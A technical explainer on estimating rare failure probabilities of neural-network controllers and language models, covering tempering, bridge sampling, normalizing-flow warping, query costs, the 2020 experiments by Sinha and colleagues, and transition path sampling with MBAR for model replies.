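In tempering, Cₖ is at most 1, so subtracting Cₖ − 1 raises the error. If the samples from Pₖ happen to include too many cases close to failure, the denominator of Êₖ is too small and the numerator of Êₖ₊₁ is too large. Both ratios are then too large, so their errors do not cancel.

The formula omits a covariance because its proof assumes that the failing fraction is independent of the ratios. In the algorithm, the failing fraction and the denominator of the last ratio come from the same samples. If B is the average in that denominator, the missing covariance adds 2(1 − 1/B)/N to the error, which is less than 2/N.

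The table applies this to the four-outcome example. It gives the errors as multiples of 1/N, calculated from the exact probabilities. The last row of the last column includes the missing term.

| Step | Overlap G | One-sided importance sampling | Geometric bridge | Added by sharing samples with the next factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9965 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.9935 | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
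| 3 | 0.9869 | 0.152 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.9695 | 0.356 | 0.128 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.9080 | 0.946 | 0.426 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.9943 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.175 |
| Sum | | 1.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With s = 0.5, the failing fraction adds 1/N. The bridge's total relative variance is then (0.67 + 0.63 + 1)/N = 2.30/N, which gives a relative standard error of 4.8% with 1,000 samples per distribution. Without the missing term, the standard error would be 4.6%. One-sided importance sampling uses each set of samples only once, so it has no sharing term, and its total is 2.61/N, or a standard error of 5.1%. The bridge more than halves the variance of the ratios taken separately, but using the samples twice cancels most of that reduction.

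Bridge sampling improves the final estimate only slightly when steps are short and well chosen. It mainly protects against steps that turn out too long. If the example went to β = 3 in a single step, the total error would be about 12/N with the geometric bridge and 322/N with one-sided importance sampling.

### A simpler bound

Sinha and colleagues also give a bound that needs only the worst overlap. If 1/Gₖ² is at most D at every step, the relative mean-square error is at most

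2KD/N.

Each of the K terms in the first sum is at most D − 1. Because Cₖ cannot be negative, the sum over shared samples adds at most 2(K − 1)/N. The failing fraction adds at most 2/N if s is at least one third, which is why that condition is needed. Together these bounds come to 2KD/N, and another 2/N covers the missing covariance.

The bound is loose. In the example, D is 1.21, so the bound is 14.6/N, more than six times the actual error. But a tester can use it to plan a run in advance. Since G² is at least α, D is at most 1/α, or 3.3. A one-in-a-million failure takes 11 steps, so the error is at most about 75/N, including the missing term. With N = 1,000, the relative standard error is then at most about 27% if the assumptions hold. Plain sampling has an error of about 1,000,000/N for the same failure.

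### Reading the error off a single run

A tester can estimate every term in the formula from one run, using averages the algorithm has already computed. The numerator of Êₖ divided by its denominator gives the ratio of masses, and their product gives Gₖ². In the first step of the example, the ratio is 0.546 / 1.819 = 0.300, and the product is 0.546 × 1.819 = 0.993, the square of 0.9965.

Computing Cₖ requires one more average. Each sample from Pₖ contributes one term to the denominator of Êₖ and another to the numerator of Êₖ₊₁. Cₖ is the average of the product of these two terms, divided by the product of their averages. The largest entries show where the run lost precision. In the example, step 5 contributes most, so adding a value of β between steps 4 and 5 would help more than adding one anywhere else.

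These error estimates rest on two assumptions. N must be large enough for the values of β to settle near fixed numbers and for the variance approximations to hold. The chains must also mix well enough for the samples from each distribution to behave like independent draws. After resampling, many samples start as copies of one another, and eight moves may not separate them. If 1,000 samples carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the true standard error is twice the reported one. Micaletto proves that the number of draws the optimal bridge requires grows in proportion to the time a chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, and that no analysis can avoid this in the worst case. For draws from long chains, Micaletto and Vehtari (2025) correct for correlation by replacing the number of MCMC draws with an effective number estimated from their correlation over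 time. That correction does not apply directly to many short chains that start from copies of the same samples, where comparing independent runs is more reliable.

High estimated overlap can also be misleading. If the samples from two neighbours both miss the same region of failures, the averages describe only the regions the samples visited, and G still looks excellent. Micaletto shows that no test of the bridge output can detect sampler errors that are constant across the region where the two distributions overlap.

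### Warping the samples closer together

Adding intermediate distributions would increase the overlap between neighbours, but each one needs another round of model or simulator runs. Warping instead increases the overlap between the existing distributions by applying a different invertible transformation to each set of samples. This works because such transformations do not change the normalising constants.

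For example, the density exp(−x²/8) describes a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, and its total mass is 5.013. Let y = x/2. The samples now have standard deviation 1, and because the transformation halves every length, the density has to double to 2 exp(−y²/2). Its mass is still 5.013. In general, if y = Wₖ(x) and Vₖ is the inverse of Wₖ, the transformed density is

φₖ(y) = ρₖ(Vₖ(y)) |det JVₖ(y)|,

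where JVₖ is the matrix of first derivatives of Vₖ. The determinant corrects for the change in volume, so φₖ has the same total mass Zₖ as ρₖ. This correction uses the derivatives of the transformation only, and so avoids the second derivatives of the score that make plain gradient descent impractical.

A simple transformation of the samples can greatly reduce the bridge error, as the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4 shows. The adaptive rule sets the first β at about 0.31, which makes the tempered distribution almost exactly the base distribution shifted 0.31 to the left. Without a transformation, the overlap is 0.988 and the bridge error is 0.05/N. Shifting the tempered samples 0.31 to the right makes the two distributions nearly identical and removes almost all of the error. A simple shift helps less in later steps, because the penalty stops at the threshold and the tempered distribution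 no longer has a normal shape.

Early warping methods used transformations of this kind. *Normalizing Constant Estimation with Gaussianized Bridge Sampling* (2019) describes the version that Meng and Schilling published in 2002, which shifts, rescales and symmetrises a distribution until it resembles a normal one. Sinha and colleagues instead use a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalising flow, which can also straighten curved distributions. It shifts and rescales each coordinate by amounts that depend on the coordinates before it, so the inverse and the determinant are easy to compute.

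### The training objective and the warped estimator

To make the samples x₁, …, x_N from Pₖ look standard normal, training minimises

Σ ( ½|Wₖ(xᵢ)|² − log|det JWₖ(xᵢ)| ).

The squared length pulls the transformed samples toward zero, and the determinant term penalises the flow for squeezing them together. In one dimension, if the flow can only multiply by a positive constant a, the minimum is at a = 1/√(mean of xᵢ²), which gives the transformed samples a mean square of 1. For a general flow, minimising this sum amounts to minimising how far the distribution of the transformed samples is from the standard normal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

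If every transformed distribution Qₖ is close to the same normal distribution, neighbouring ones are also close to each other. Sinha and colleagues train the flows toward a normal distribution because this needs no new simulator runs, whereas training them to bring neighbours together directly would need new runs at each training step. They start each flow from the weights of the previous one, since successive distributions are similar.

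With the geometric bridge, the estimator keeps its form:

Êₖ = (average of √(φₖ(y)/φₖ₋₁(y)) over Qₖ₋₁) / (average of √(φₖ₋₁(y)/φₖ(y)) over Qₖ).

If both flows were perfect, φₖ would equal φₖ₋₁ times the ratio of masses, so a single sample would give that ratio exactly. The error formula also stays the same, except that it uses the overlaps of the transformed distributions. But evaluating φₖ at a point that came from Pₖ₋₁ means mapping that point back through Vₖ to a case the simulator has never run, so warping takes 2N additional scores at each step.

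The MCMC moves use the flow too. The algorithm converts a case x to y, rotates y and the momentum as if y were exactly normal, and converts the result back to x. The half-kicks use the slope of the score with respect to y, which is the slope with respect to x multiplied by the flow's derivatives. A narrow, curved failure region in x can become rounder in y, where moves of one length work well in every direction. As with a surrogate's gradient, imperfections in the flow only lead to more rejected moves, because the acceptance rule uses the true tempered density.

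### When training falls short

The error formula for the warped estimator assumes that training reaches the minimum of its objective. Sinha and colleagues concede that this can be difficult for deep networks, whose training can settle in a poor solution. The bridge identity holds for any invertible transformation, so it remains valid when the flow is poorly trained, but overlap is no longer guaranteed to improve. The paper states that warping reduces the distance between neighbouring distributions, yet two flows with different errors can push similar distributions apart.

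This risk grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose two neighbours are identical normal distributions in 100 dimensions, the size of the rocket-landing problem, so that G is 1. The tester rescales each to look standard normal, using the covariance of its own 1,000 independent samples. The two covariance estimates have different small errors, so the overlap of the rescaled distributions drops to about 0.26, and the error of the ratio rises from zero to roughly 26/N. Micaletto and Vehtari also found problems in high dimensions when they tested warping on Bayesian models. Matching means and covariances gave modest gains where the ordinary bridge was already reliable, but it got worse or failed where there were too few draws for the number of dimensions. Starting each flow from the previous one's weights should reduce the problem, because neighbouring flows then share part of their error.

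A flexible flow can also overfit. By a rough count, the network that Sinha and colleagues used for the 24-dimensional CarRacing task has well over 10,000 adjustable weights, and it trains on 1,000 samples. It could make those samples look normally distributed without doing the same for the distribution they came from. The algorithm then computes the ratio from the same samples, so it would overestimate the overlap. Micaletto analyses a similar case, in which the tester fits one of the two distributions to draws that are later used in the estimate. This causes a small bias that shrinks faster than the random error as the sample size grows, though earlier work found that the bias increases with dimension. Fitting on one half of the samples and estimating on the other half removes it. A tester can do the same with flows and also compute the unwarped ratio from the stored scores. If warping does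 not clearly increase G on the held-out samples, the unwarped ratio is the better one to use.

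## What the method costs compared with plain sampling

Warping uses extra simulator runs to reduce the error, as does tempering as a whole. Plain sampling runs the model once for each case it draws. Tempering with only 1,000 samples may run the model 100,000 times, because every sample moves several times at every step. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how rare the failure is, how long each case takes to run and score, and how many definitions of failure the tester wants to study.

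### Counting the queries

Sinha and colleagues measure cost in queries. One query is one run of the simulator, which returns the score of a case and the gradient of that score. With N samples, K tempering steps and T moves per step, a run takes

N(1 + KT)

queries. The 1 stands for the first draw from P0, and the KT for the moves. Resampling, the search for the next β and the unwarped ratios all use stored scores and add nothing. Warping adds its 2N extra scores at each step, or 2KN queries in all. With eight moves per step, the warped total is N(1 + 10K), so a run with 1,000 samples and 11 steps takes 111,000 queries.

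Most of these queries go into separating the copies that resampling makes. The original form of subset simulation uses fewer queries, because it lengthens the survivors' chains with only about one move per sample. Catanach and Beck prefer to copy the survivors first and then move every copy several times. This takes more model runs, but the chains can run in parallel and have more steps in which to separate.

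### Multiplying cost by error

To compare two methods, we multiply the number of queries by the relative mean-square error. A smaller product is better. Doubling N doubles the number of queries and halves the error, so the product does not depend on the size of the run. Dividing the product by the square of the relative standard error we want gives the number of queries needed. For a relative standard error of 10%, this is 100 times the product.

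For plain sampling, the product is (1 − p)/p, or about 1/p. For tempering, the simple error bound of 2KD/N gives a product of at most 2KD(1 + 10K), where D is 1 if neighbouring distributions overlap perfectly. K grows in proportion to log(1/p), so the product grows as log(p)².

Catanach and Beck find that the number of model runs grows more slowly, as log(1/p), when the number of samples per level, N, is fixed. But errors accumulate across levels, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* gives as a reason to keep the number of levels, K, small. To keep the final error fixed, N must therefore grow in proportion to K, which adds the second factor of log(1/p).

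The table gives both products for α = 0.3 and eight moves per step, with warping and perfect overlap. A higher stopping fraction s sometimes requires one more step.

| Failure probability | Plain sampling | Tempering, s = 0.5 | Tempering, s = 0.9 | Gain from tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 328 (4 steps) | 328 (4 steps) | 0.3 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 732 (6 steps) | 732 (6 steps) | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 1,296 (8 steps) | 1,296 (8 steps) | 7.7 |
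| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 1,638 (9 steps) | 2,020 (10 steps) | 50 to 61 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 2,442 (11 steps) | 2,904 (12 steps) | 340 to 410 |

The two methods need the same number of queries at a failure probability of about 0.0020 with s = 0.5 and about 0.0014 with s = 0.9, or one failure in roughly 500 to 700 cases. When failures are more common than this, plain sampling needs fewer queries.

These figures could be too high or too low. They assume perfect overlap, which is optimistic, but the bound also assumes the worst case for the errors that neighbouring ratios share. In the four-outcome example, where p is 0.001, the exact error without warping is 2.30/N and the run takes 49N queries. Their product is 113, far below the 732 in the table and almost nine times better than plain sampling. However, that example assumes that the chains mix perfectly, and real chains can do much worse.

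### The 2020 experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on six problems in 2020. They gave plain sampling, multilevel splitting and tempering roughly the same number of queries, between 71,000 and 111,000 depending on the problem, and ran each method ten times. The systems were small even by 2020 standards. The MountainCar controller has 337 parameters, and one of the racing agents has about 4,000.

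The table lists the measured relative mean-square errors and the error that theory predicts for plain sampling with the same number of queries. The last column divides this predicted error by the measured error of warped tempering. For Rocket 1, warped tempering reached an error of 0.0102 with 91,000 queries. Plain sampling would need about 4.3 million queries to match that, so the ratio is 47.

| Problem | p | Queries | Plain, predicted | Plain, measured | Splitting | Tempering | Tempering with warping | Gain |
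|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 | 2.50 | 1.1821 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 | 490 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 | 0.62 | 0.2410 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 | 6.5 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 0.48 | 1.1039 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 | 47 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 | 0.059 | 0.0865 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 | 7.5 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 0.44 | 1.0866 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 | – |
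| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 | 1.04 | 0.9508 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 | – |

The two racing agents have no gain figure because Sinha and colleagues reported only the variance of those estimates. They could not measure bias because their reference values, from two million plain runs, were too uncertain. Variance alone can make a method look better than it is, since an estimator that always returned zero would have zero variance.

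The measured gains are imprecise because ten trials fix a mean-square error only to within a factor of two or three, if the errors are roughly normally distributed. The gain could be from 160 to 1,000 on the two-dimensional problem and from 2 to 13 on MountainCar. The ranges for all four problems stay above 1, so warped tempering very probably beat plain sampling on them. Its lead over splitting is less certain. It had the lower error on all six problems, but with ten trials per method, chance alone could usually produce an error ratio of up to about 3.7. Among the first four problems, only MountainCar exceeded that ratio. By the paper's formula for counting queries, splitting also got up to 12% fewer queries, but that difference is too small to matter.

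On the two-dimensional problem, Sinha and colleagues also varied the threshold to see when the adaptive methods outperform plain sampling. All of the adaptive methods did better for failure probabilities below about 10⁻³, and plain sampling did better above that. This agrees with the calculated break-even point.

The estimates were precise enough to support design decisions. The two rockets differ in their booster thrusters, which can supply 15% of the main engine's thrust on Rocket 1 and 10% on Rocket 2. The engineers wanted to know whether each rocket misses a landing pad with a 15-metre radius more than once in 100,000 flights. Plain sampling could show that Rocket 2 does, but only warped tempering could show with confidence that Rocket 1 does too, which means the engineers would need a larger pad or a better rocket. In the racing task, plain sampling could not distinguish the two agents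 at rewards below 160, whereas warped tempering clearly favoured WorldModelRacer.

### Whether splitting really lost on MountainCar

On MountainCar, where the failure region has an awkward shape, theory puts the error of plain sampling at 0.62 with 101,000 queries. That is higher than the measured errors of splitting (0.54) and unwarped tempering (0.39). Plain sampling had a lower measured error, 0.24, but theory makes that measurement unnecessary.

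Plain sampling was evidently lucky on MountainCar. Each trial should contain 1.6 failures on average, and ten such trials produce a mean-square error of 0.241 or less only about 4% of the time. Splitting therefore seems to have been about as good as plain sampling on this problem, and ten trials are too few to distinguish its apparent gain of 1.14 from no gain. On Rocket 1, plain sampling was unlucky by a similar factor, with a measured error of 1.10 against a predicted 0.48.

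The awkward shape did affect the error, though. The adaptive rule keeps D at or below 1/α, so with ten steps and 1,000 samples, the error without warping should be at most about 0.07. The measured error was 0.39, more than five times that. For the two racing agents, the variance alone was more than ten times the bound. Either there were too few samples or the chains mixed poorly. A tester who used the formula to estimate the error after a single run would have greatly underestimated it.

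With warping, the results on the first four problems are closer to theory. The bound, assuming perfect overlap, predicts errors of 0.022, 0.020, 0.018 and 0.014. The measured errors were below the predicted values on the two-dimensional problem and both rockets, but 4.7 times the predicted value on MountainCar. At the efficiency measured on MountainCar, tempering would match plain sampling at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.002.

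### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the work by Sinha and colleagues and published the four reviews. The most critical reviewer argued that the kink in the penalty violates the smoothness and reversibility that HMC requires. This reviewer proposed an extra check in the leapfrog code and wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." Two of the other reviewers wanted the issue settled in the final version.

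The objection seems too strong, since such kinks make HMC less efficient but don't bias it in the long run. The same reviewer's request for many more samples was better justified, because the errors without warping far exceeded the bound.

The reviewer also asked for a test on a problem with a known answer, and doubted that 50 million plain samples were enough to give accurate reference values for complicated simulators. The two-dimensional problem is such a test, because its failure probability is known exactly, and warped tempering came within about 7% of it. For MountainCar, the 50 million samples contain about 800 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within 3.5%, which is small compared with the measured error of 31%. The concern applies more to the racing agents, whose reference values are based on about 50 and 19 failures.

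Two reviewers wanted comparisons with more methods, but the published paper still lacks them. Splitting is the only alternative to plain sampling in the table. The paper describes importance sampling with a fitted proposal as one of the two main approaches to rare events but does not test it.

Later work supports the method's use of gradients and flows. Tit and colleagues' results favour gradients when failures are extremely rare. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) finds that estimates of failure probability improve when the importance-sampling proposal is placed in a flow's latent space, where the variables are roughly normal. When there are two separate failure regions, a proposal in the original space wastes many samples on the unlikely cases between them, while samples from the latent proposal land closer to the failures. Sinha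 and colleagues mention that their trained flows can also serve as importance samplers. A tester who has finished a tempered run could therefore draw further cases from the last flow at one query each.

### Costs that the count leaves out

This count treats computing a score and its gradient as one query. For most models, computing the gradient takes at least as long as computing the score. If each move counts as two queries, the warped total rises from N(1 + 10K) to N(1 + 18K). The gain on Rocket 2 then falls from 7.5 to about 4, and the calculated break-even point moves from one failure in 500 cases to about one in 1,300. On the racing task, a surrogate supplied the gradients, so the simulator did not have to compute them, but fitting the surrogate took extra computation.

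A surrogate can also reduce the count, but it may lose failure regions. If it replaces the simulator in a share d of the moves, T falls to (1 − d)T. If one move in eight still uses the simulator, the total drops to N(1 + 3K), less than a third of the full count, and warping accounts for two-thirds of what remains.

Unlike plain sampling, the method needs tuning, which can cancel a modest gain in efficiency. A tester who tried Sinha and colleagues' four values of T and four of α on a new system, changing one setting at a time, would need seven tuning runs before the final run. Those eight runs would more than cancel a 7.5-fold gain.

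Training the flow takes time but no queries. Each tempering step trained the networks for 100 passes over 1,000 samples in batches of 100. That is 1,000 updates per step, or 11,000 over a run of 11 steps. The training time hardly matters when one simulation lasts up to a minute, as in the racing task, but for a small classifier that scores thousands of images a second, training the flow could take longer than the rest of the run.

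Tempering also has to run many of its simulations in sequence. Each sample must finish one move before starting the next, so ten steps of eight moves take at least 81 rounds of simulation, however many processors are available. For a racing agent, at a minute per simulation, that is at least 81 minutes, while plain sampling could finish in one minute with 101,000 processors. The difference begins to matter when there are more processors than samples. On the 96-core machines that Sinha and colleagues used, 1,000 samples keep every core busy, so either method takes about 18 hours.

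Splitting is even harder to run in parallel. In the paper's setup, it moved only about 90 samples at a time, ten times each, at each of about 110 levels. These 1,100 rounds must run one after another, so at a minute per simulation they would take about 18 hours even with unlimited processors.

### Generating a case and judging it

So far, one query has covered both producing a case and scoring it. A driving simulator produces the score as part of the run. With a learned judge, scoring is a separate step and can take much more or much less time than producing the case. A classifier reads a finished reply in one pass, usually in far less time than a language model takes to write it token by token. A large model that reasons at length before scoring may take longer than the reply took to write, and a human reader nearly always does.

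Tempering is more useful when the judge is slow, because it needs fewer verdicts. To estimate a rate of 10⁻⁵ to within 10%, plain sampling needs ten million verdicts, while tempering needs about 164,000 at the efficiency in the table above. A tester can reduce the slow judge's workload by first using a quick classifier to discard obviously harmless cases, but the estimate will then miss any failures the classifier discards.

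Several definitions of failure favour plain sampling, because the cases it produces do not depend on the definition. Let g be the time to generate a case, j the time to judge it, M the number of definitions and A the cost–error product of tempering. For the same precision, the total times are in proportion to

(g + Mj)/p for plain sampling and MA(g + j) for tempering.

To estimate failure probabilities under M definitions of failure, plain sampling generates its cases once and judges them M times, while tempering has to repeat both steps for each definition. Given the efficiencies in the table, if judging a case takes 1% as long as generating it, tempering is faster for only a single definition at p = 10⁻³, for up to eight at 10⁻⁴, and for up to about 150 at 10⁻⁵. If judging takes more than 1.7% of the generation time at 10⁻⁵, tempering is faster for any number of definitions, because judging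 the stored plain cases once takes longer than a complete tempered run.

### Reusing samples when the definition changes

Cases stored from plain sampling can be reused with any judge, threshold or type of failure, including types nobody had thought of when the cases were drawn. The cases are independent draws from P0, so the share that meets a new definition of failure estimates the probability of that failure.

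A tempered run can be reused for a different threshold on the same score. Sinha and colleagues plotted failure rates for a whole range of milder thresholds from runs aimed at the strictest one. The stored samples only need their penalty removed, by giving each case a weight of exp(βₖe). In the four-outcome example, suppose the tester decides that an excess of 1 should also count as failure, which raises the true probability to 0.01. After step 4, the total mass has shrunk to 0.0081 of its original size, failures make up 12.3% of the samples, and cases with an excess of 1 make up 17.4%. The weight of those cases is exp(1.852), or 6.37, so the estimate is

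0.0081 × (0.123 + 0.174 × 6.37) = 0.010.

For a stricter threshold, the tester can count how many of the final samples pass it, or continue tempering from them if too few do.

The samples are harder to reuse with a new judge. Cases that the new judge rates as dangerous but the old score rated as safe become rarer at every step, while their weights grow. By the end of the four-outcome run, a case with an excess of 3 has a weight of about 5,100, so one more or one fewer such case would change the estimate completely. In effect, only the first 1,000 samples, drawn from P0 before any tempering, are of much use for estimating the failure rate under the new definition. If that rate is one in 10,000, those samples probably contain no failures.

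Liu and colleagues tested the effect of widening the definition of failure, though not for tempering. On the story-writing task, they set up several methods for a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused the same samples for a threshold of 3. At the threshold of 5, two methods that learn a proposal aimed at that event were within 8% of the reference rate. At 3, the same two methods gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, because their proposals seldom produce stories that score between 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues also prove that an ideal proposal for the original event gives zero probability to anything the wider definition adds.

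Their own method, weighted ensemble, stayed within 15% of the reference in all four versions tested, and within about 2% in the three that use the model's internal representations. Those three are indistinguishable from the reference, which contains only about 300 such stories and is itself uncertain by 6%. Weighted ensemble draws every token from the original model and keeps track of the weights, so its estimates are unbiased for any new definition of failure. They may still be imprecise, because if the new failures are unrelated to the signals that guided the copying, the samples should be no better than the same number of plain ones.

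### A decision rule and a budget

Plain sampling is the default because its error bar is reliable once it has found a few dozen failures, it cannot get stuck in one failure region, and its cases remain useful when the definition of failure changes. Tempering makes sense if the failure is rare enough for the gain to outweigh the work left out of the query count, the score is graded, the samples can move by small steps, and the tester has only a few definitions in mind. Between about one failure in 500 and one in 10,000, the calculated gain is less than eightfold, and gradients and tuning can use up most of it. For language models the gain may be even smaller, since the largest that Liu and colleagues list for weighted ensemble on one story prompt is 2.16.

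Suppose a simulator takes one second of processor time to run a case, a learned judge takes 0.1 seconds to score it, and the tester wants a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling needs 100/p cases. For tempering, we start from the bound that assumes perfect overlap and warping, and count each move as two calls. We multiply the number of samples by five because the error on MountainCar was nearly five times the bound, and we add two tuning runs of 1,000 samples each.

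| Failure probability | Plain sampling, processor-days | Tempering, processor-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 13 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 127 | 23 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,270 | 33 |

At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the tempering budget allows 9,000 samples. The tester should split them into nine independent runs of 1,000, because the spread of the nine estimates is a more reliable measure of error than the formula. Each additional judge adds 12 days to plain sampling and 19 to tempering, so plain sampling is faster from the sixteenth judge on.

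With these assumptions, the break-even point is about one failure in 15,000 cases, much rarer than the one in 500 that the query count alone suggests. The tester can check whether p is above or below this point by drawing 50,000 plain cases, which takes about 15 hours. At the break-even rate, this sample would contain three or four failures on average. If it contains ten, continuing with plain sampling is better. If it contains none, the 95% upper bound on p is 6 × 10⁻⁵, just below the break-even rate, and tempering is better. With one to four failures, the two methods require about the same effort, and plain sampling is preferable because its cases can be reused.

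## Tempering and bridge sampling on language-model outputs

The 2020 method treats a case as a list of numbers that small changes can move toward failure. A language model's reply is a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the method's gradient updates and warping flows can't work on it directly. Replies also differ in length. But the base distribution is unusually convenient, because the model gives the exact probability of any reply and can continue any partial reply by sampling from the exact conditional distribution. A sampler can use these continuations as its moves.

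### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The tester first has to decide whether the randomness comes from the prompt or from the model's sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) separates these into two problems. In the rare-input problem, the prompt is random and the model always picks its most likely token. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied this problem, estimating how often a random input makes the model choose a given token. In the rare-output problem, the prompt is fixed and the model samples its reply.

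The same failure rate means different things for rare inputs and rare outputs. A deterministic model that fails on one prompt in a million fails every time someone sends that prompt and never on the others. If a model instead fails once in a million replies to a fixed prompt, anyone who sends that prompt often enough will eventually see a failure. The sampler for rare inputs edits the prompt and reruns the model at each move, and the tester has to specify a distribution over prompts. For rare outputs, the sampler edits the reply, and P0 is the model's distribution over replies.

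*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies rare outputs with a method closely related to tempering and bridge sampling. The method pushes replies toward extreme scores in steps, samples each step by MCMC and combines the steps with a generalisation of Bennett's estimator. Liu and colleagues group this work with methods that usually have to learn a proposal, but Dorman and Gillman's method needs no training and draws every token from the original model.

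### Tilting the distribution of replies

In the notation used so far, the distribution at strength β is

P_β(x) = P0(x) exp(−βf(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of exp(−βf(x)) under P0. This is called exponential tilting, and β is the tilt. It looks like the tempering penalty, but it has no threshold, so it keeps favouring lower scores among replies that already fail. In the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4, a tilt of 5 turns the standard normal into a normal centred on −5. The tempering penalty would instead leave the samples crowded around −4.

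Without a threshold, one run can estimate the probability of every score, from typical to extreme, and the tester can choose γ afterwards. But the sampled failures no longer appear in the same proportions as under P0, so anyone who audits them has to reweight them first.

### Cutting a reply and regrowing it

Dorman and colleagues sample from a tilted distribution using transition path sampling, an MCMC method designed for the trajectories of physical systems. Each move picks a random point in the current reply, discards everything after it and has the model write a new ending. The chain then accepts or rejects the new reply according to its score.

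Dorman and colleagues give a small example in the slides for their conference talk. The score is the automated readability index, a formula for how difficult a text is:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

The current text is "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling." It has seven words and 30 letters, so its index is 2.26. The model regenerates the last word and proposes "cloudy", which lowers the index to 0.91. The chain favors difficult text, so it accepts this change with a probability of 0.87, which corresponds to a tilt of about 0.1. The random number drawn is 0.94, which is above 0.87, so the chain keeps "dazzling".

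The acceptance rule comes from the general form of MCMC, which allows proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. If q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the chain accepts with probability min(1, r), where

r = [P_β(x′) q(x|x′)] / [P_β(x) q(x′|x)].

Let h be the opening that the move keeps, t the old ending and t′ the new one. Let L and L′ be the lengths of the old and new replies in tokens. The old reply has a tilted probability proportional to P0(h) P0(t|h) exp(−βf(x)). To propose the new one, the chain picks this cut with probability 1/L and the model writes t′ with probability P0(t′|h). Putting these terms and their counterparts for the reverse move into r gives

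r = [P0(h) P0(t′|h) exp(−βf(x′)) × P0(t|h)/L′] / [P0(h) P0(t|h) exp(−βf(x)) × P0(t′|h)/L]

= (L/L′) exp(−β(f(x′) − f(x))).

Every token probability appears once in the numerator of the acceptance ratio and once in the denominator, so they cancel. If the new ending is a billion times less likely than the old one, it should appear a billion times less often, and the model already proposes it that much less often. The tester therefore needs only the text and its score, which, as Dorman and colleagues point out, makes the method usable on closed models. However, the interface must let the tester supply the start of a reply and have the model continue it with the same decoding settings as P0.

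The factor L/L′ matters when replies vary in length. The chain picks each cut point with probability 1/50 in a 50-token reply and 1/200 in a 200-token reply, so without the correction it would over-represent the longer reply by a factor of four. In the experiments every reply has 100 tokens, so the factor is 1.

### Where the chain gets stuck

Regrowing only the ending makes the start of a reply hard to change. In a 100-token reply, only about one proposal in twenty replaces the fifth token, and such a proposal also discards nearly all the text that made the score extreme. Suppose the current text has a readability index of 14, a typical replacement has an index of 4, and β is 1. The chain then accepts the change with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. In 40,000 moves it would make about 2,000 such proposals and probably accept none of them.

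A related restriction is that the published pseudocode always keeps at least the first token of the reply. This hardly matters in the main experiment, where the prompt ends in "rhinoc" and the reply almost has to begin with "eros". With an open question, it could keep a chain from reaching a whole group of failures, for example if the chain begins with a refusal. Allowing a cut before the first token would remove the restriction.

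Dorman and colleagues suggest several better proposals but leave them for future work. An infilling model could rewrite the middle of a reply and keep both ends. A jailbreak prompt or a fine-tuned model could write endings that are more often extreme, and a smaller model could write them with less computation. With a different model as the writer, the token probabilities no longer cancel. If Q is its distribution, r gains the factor

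[P0(t′|h) Q(t|h)] / [P0(t|h) Q(t′|h)],

and the tester needs token probabilities from both models.

Another suggestion is parallel tempering, which runs chains at several tilts at once and sometimes swaps their texts. It accepts a swap between chains i and j with probability min(1, exp((βᵢ − βⱼ)(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))). A text stuck under a strong tilt can then move to a weak one, where the model can rewrite it more freely.

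### Combining samples from every tilt

The algorithm now has samples from many tilted distributions. Bridge sampling would estimate the ratio of normalizing constants for each pair of neighbouring distributions and multiply the ratios. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera published in 2008, uses all the samples together.

Suppose there are K distributions, one of them with β = 0, and Nₖ samples from distribution k. MBAR pools the samples and treats them as draws from one mixture. The weight that converts a pooled sample back to P0 is

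w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [Nₖ exp(−βₖf(x)) / Zₖ].

P0(x) is a factor in every part of the mixture, so it cancels here too. The constants Zₖ are unknown, but they have to satisfy K equations,

Zⱼ = Σₙ w(xₙ) exp(−βⱼf(xₙ)) for j = 1, …, K,

where each sum runs over the whole pool. Each weight depends on all the constants, so the algorithm solves the equations by iteration, holding Z at 1 for the base distribution. The estimate of p is then the total weight of the failing samples. (Dorman and colleagues' text gives the optimal mixture weights as 1/Nₖ, but its formula for overlap uses Nₖ, as the standard estimator does.)

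In the four-outcome example, suppose the pool has 1,000 samples from P0 and 1,000 from the tempered distribution at β = 3, where Z is 0.00178. Each failing case has a weight of 1/(1,000 × (1 + 1/0.00178)), or 1.78 × 10⁻⁶. The pool should contain about 562 failures, one from P0 and 561 from the tempered distribution. Their weights add up to 0.001, the true failure probability.

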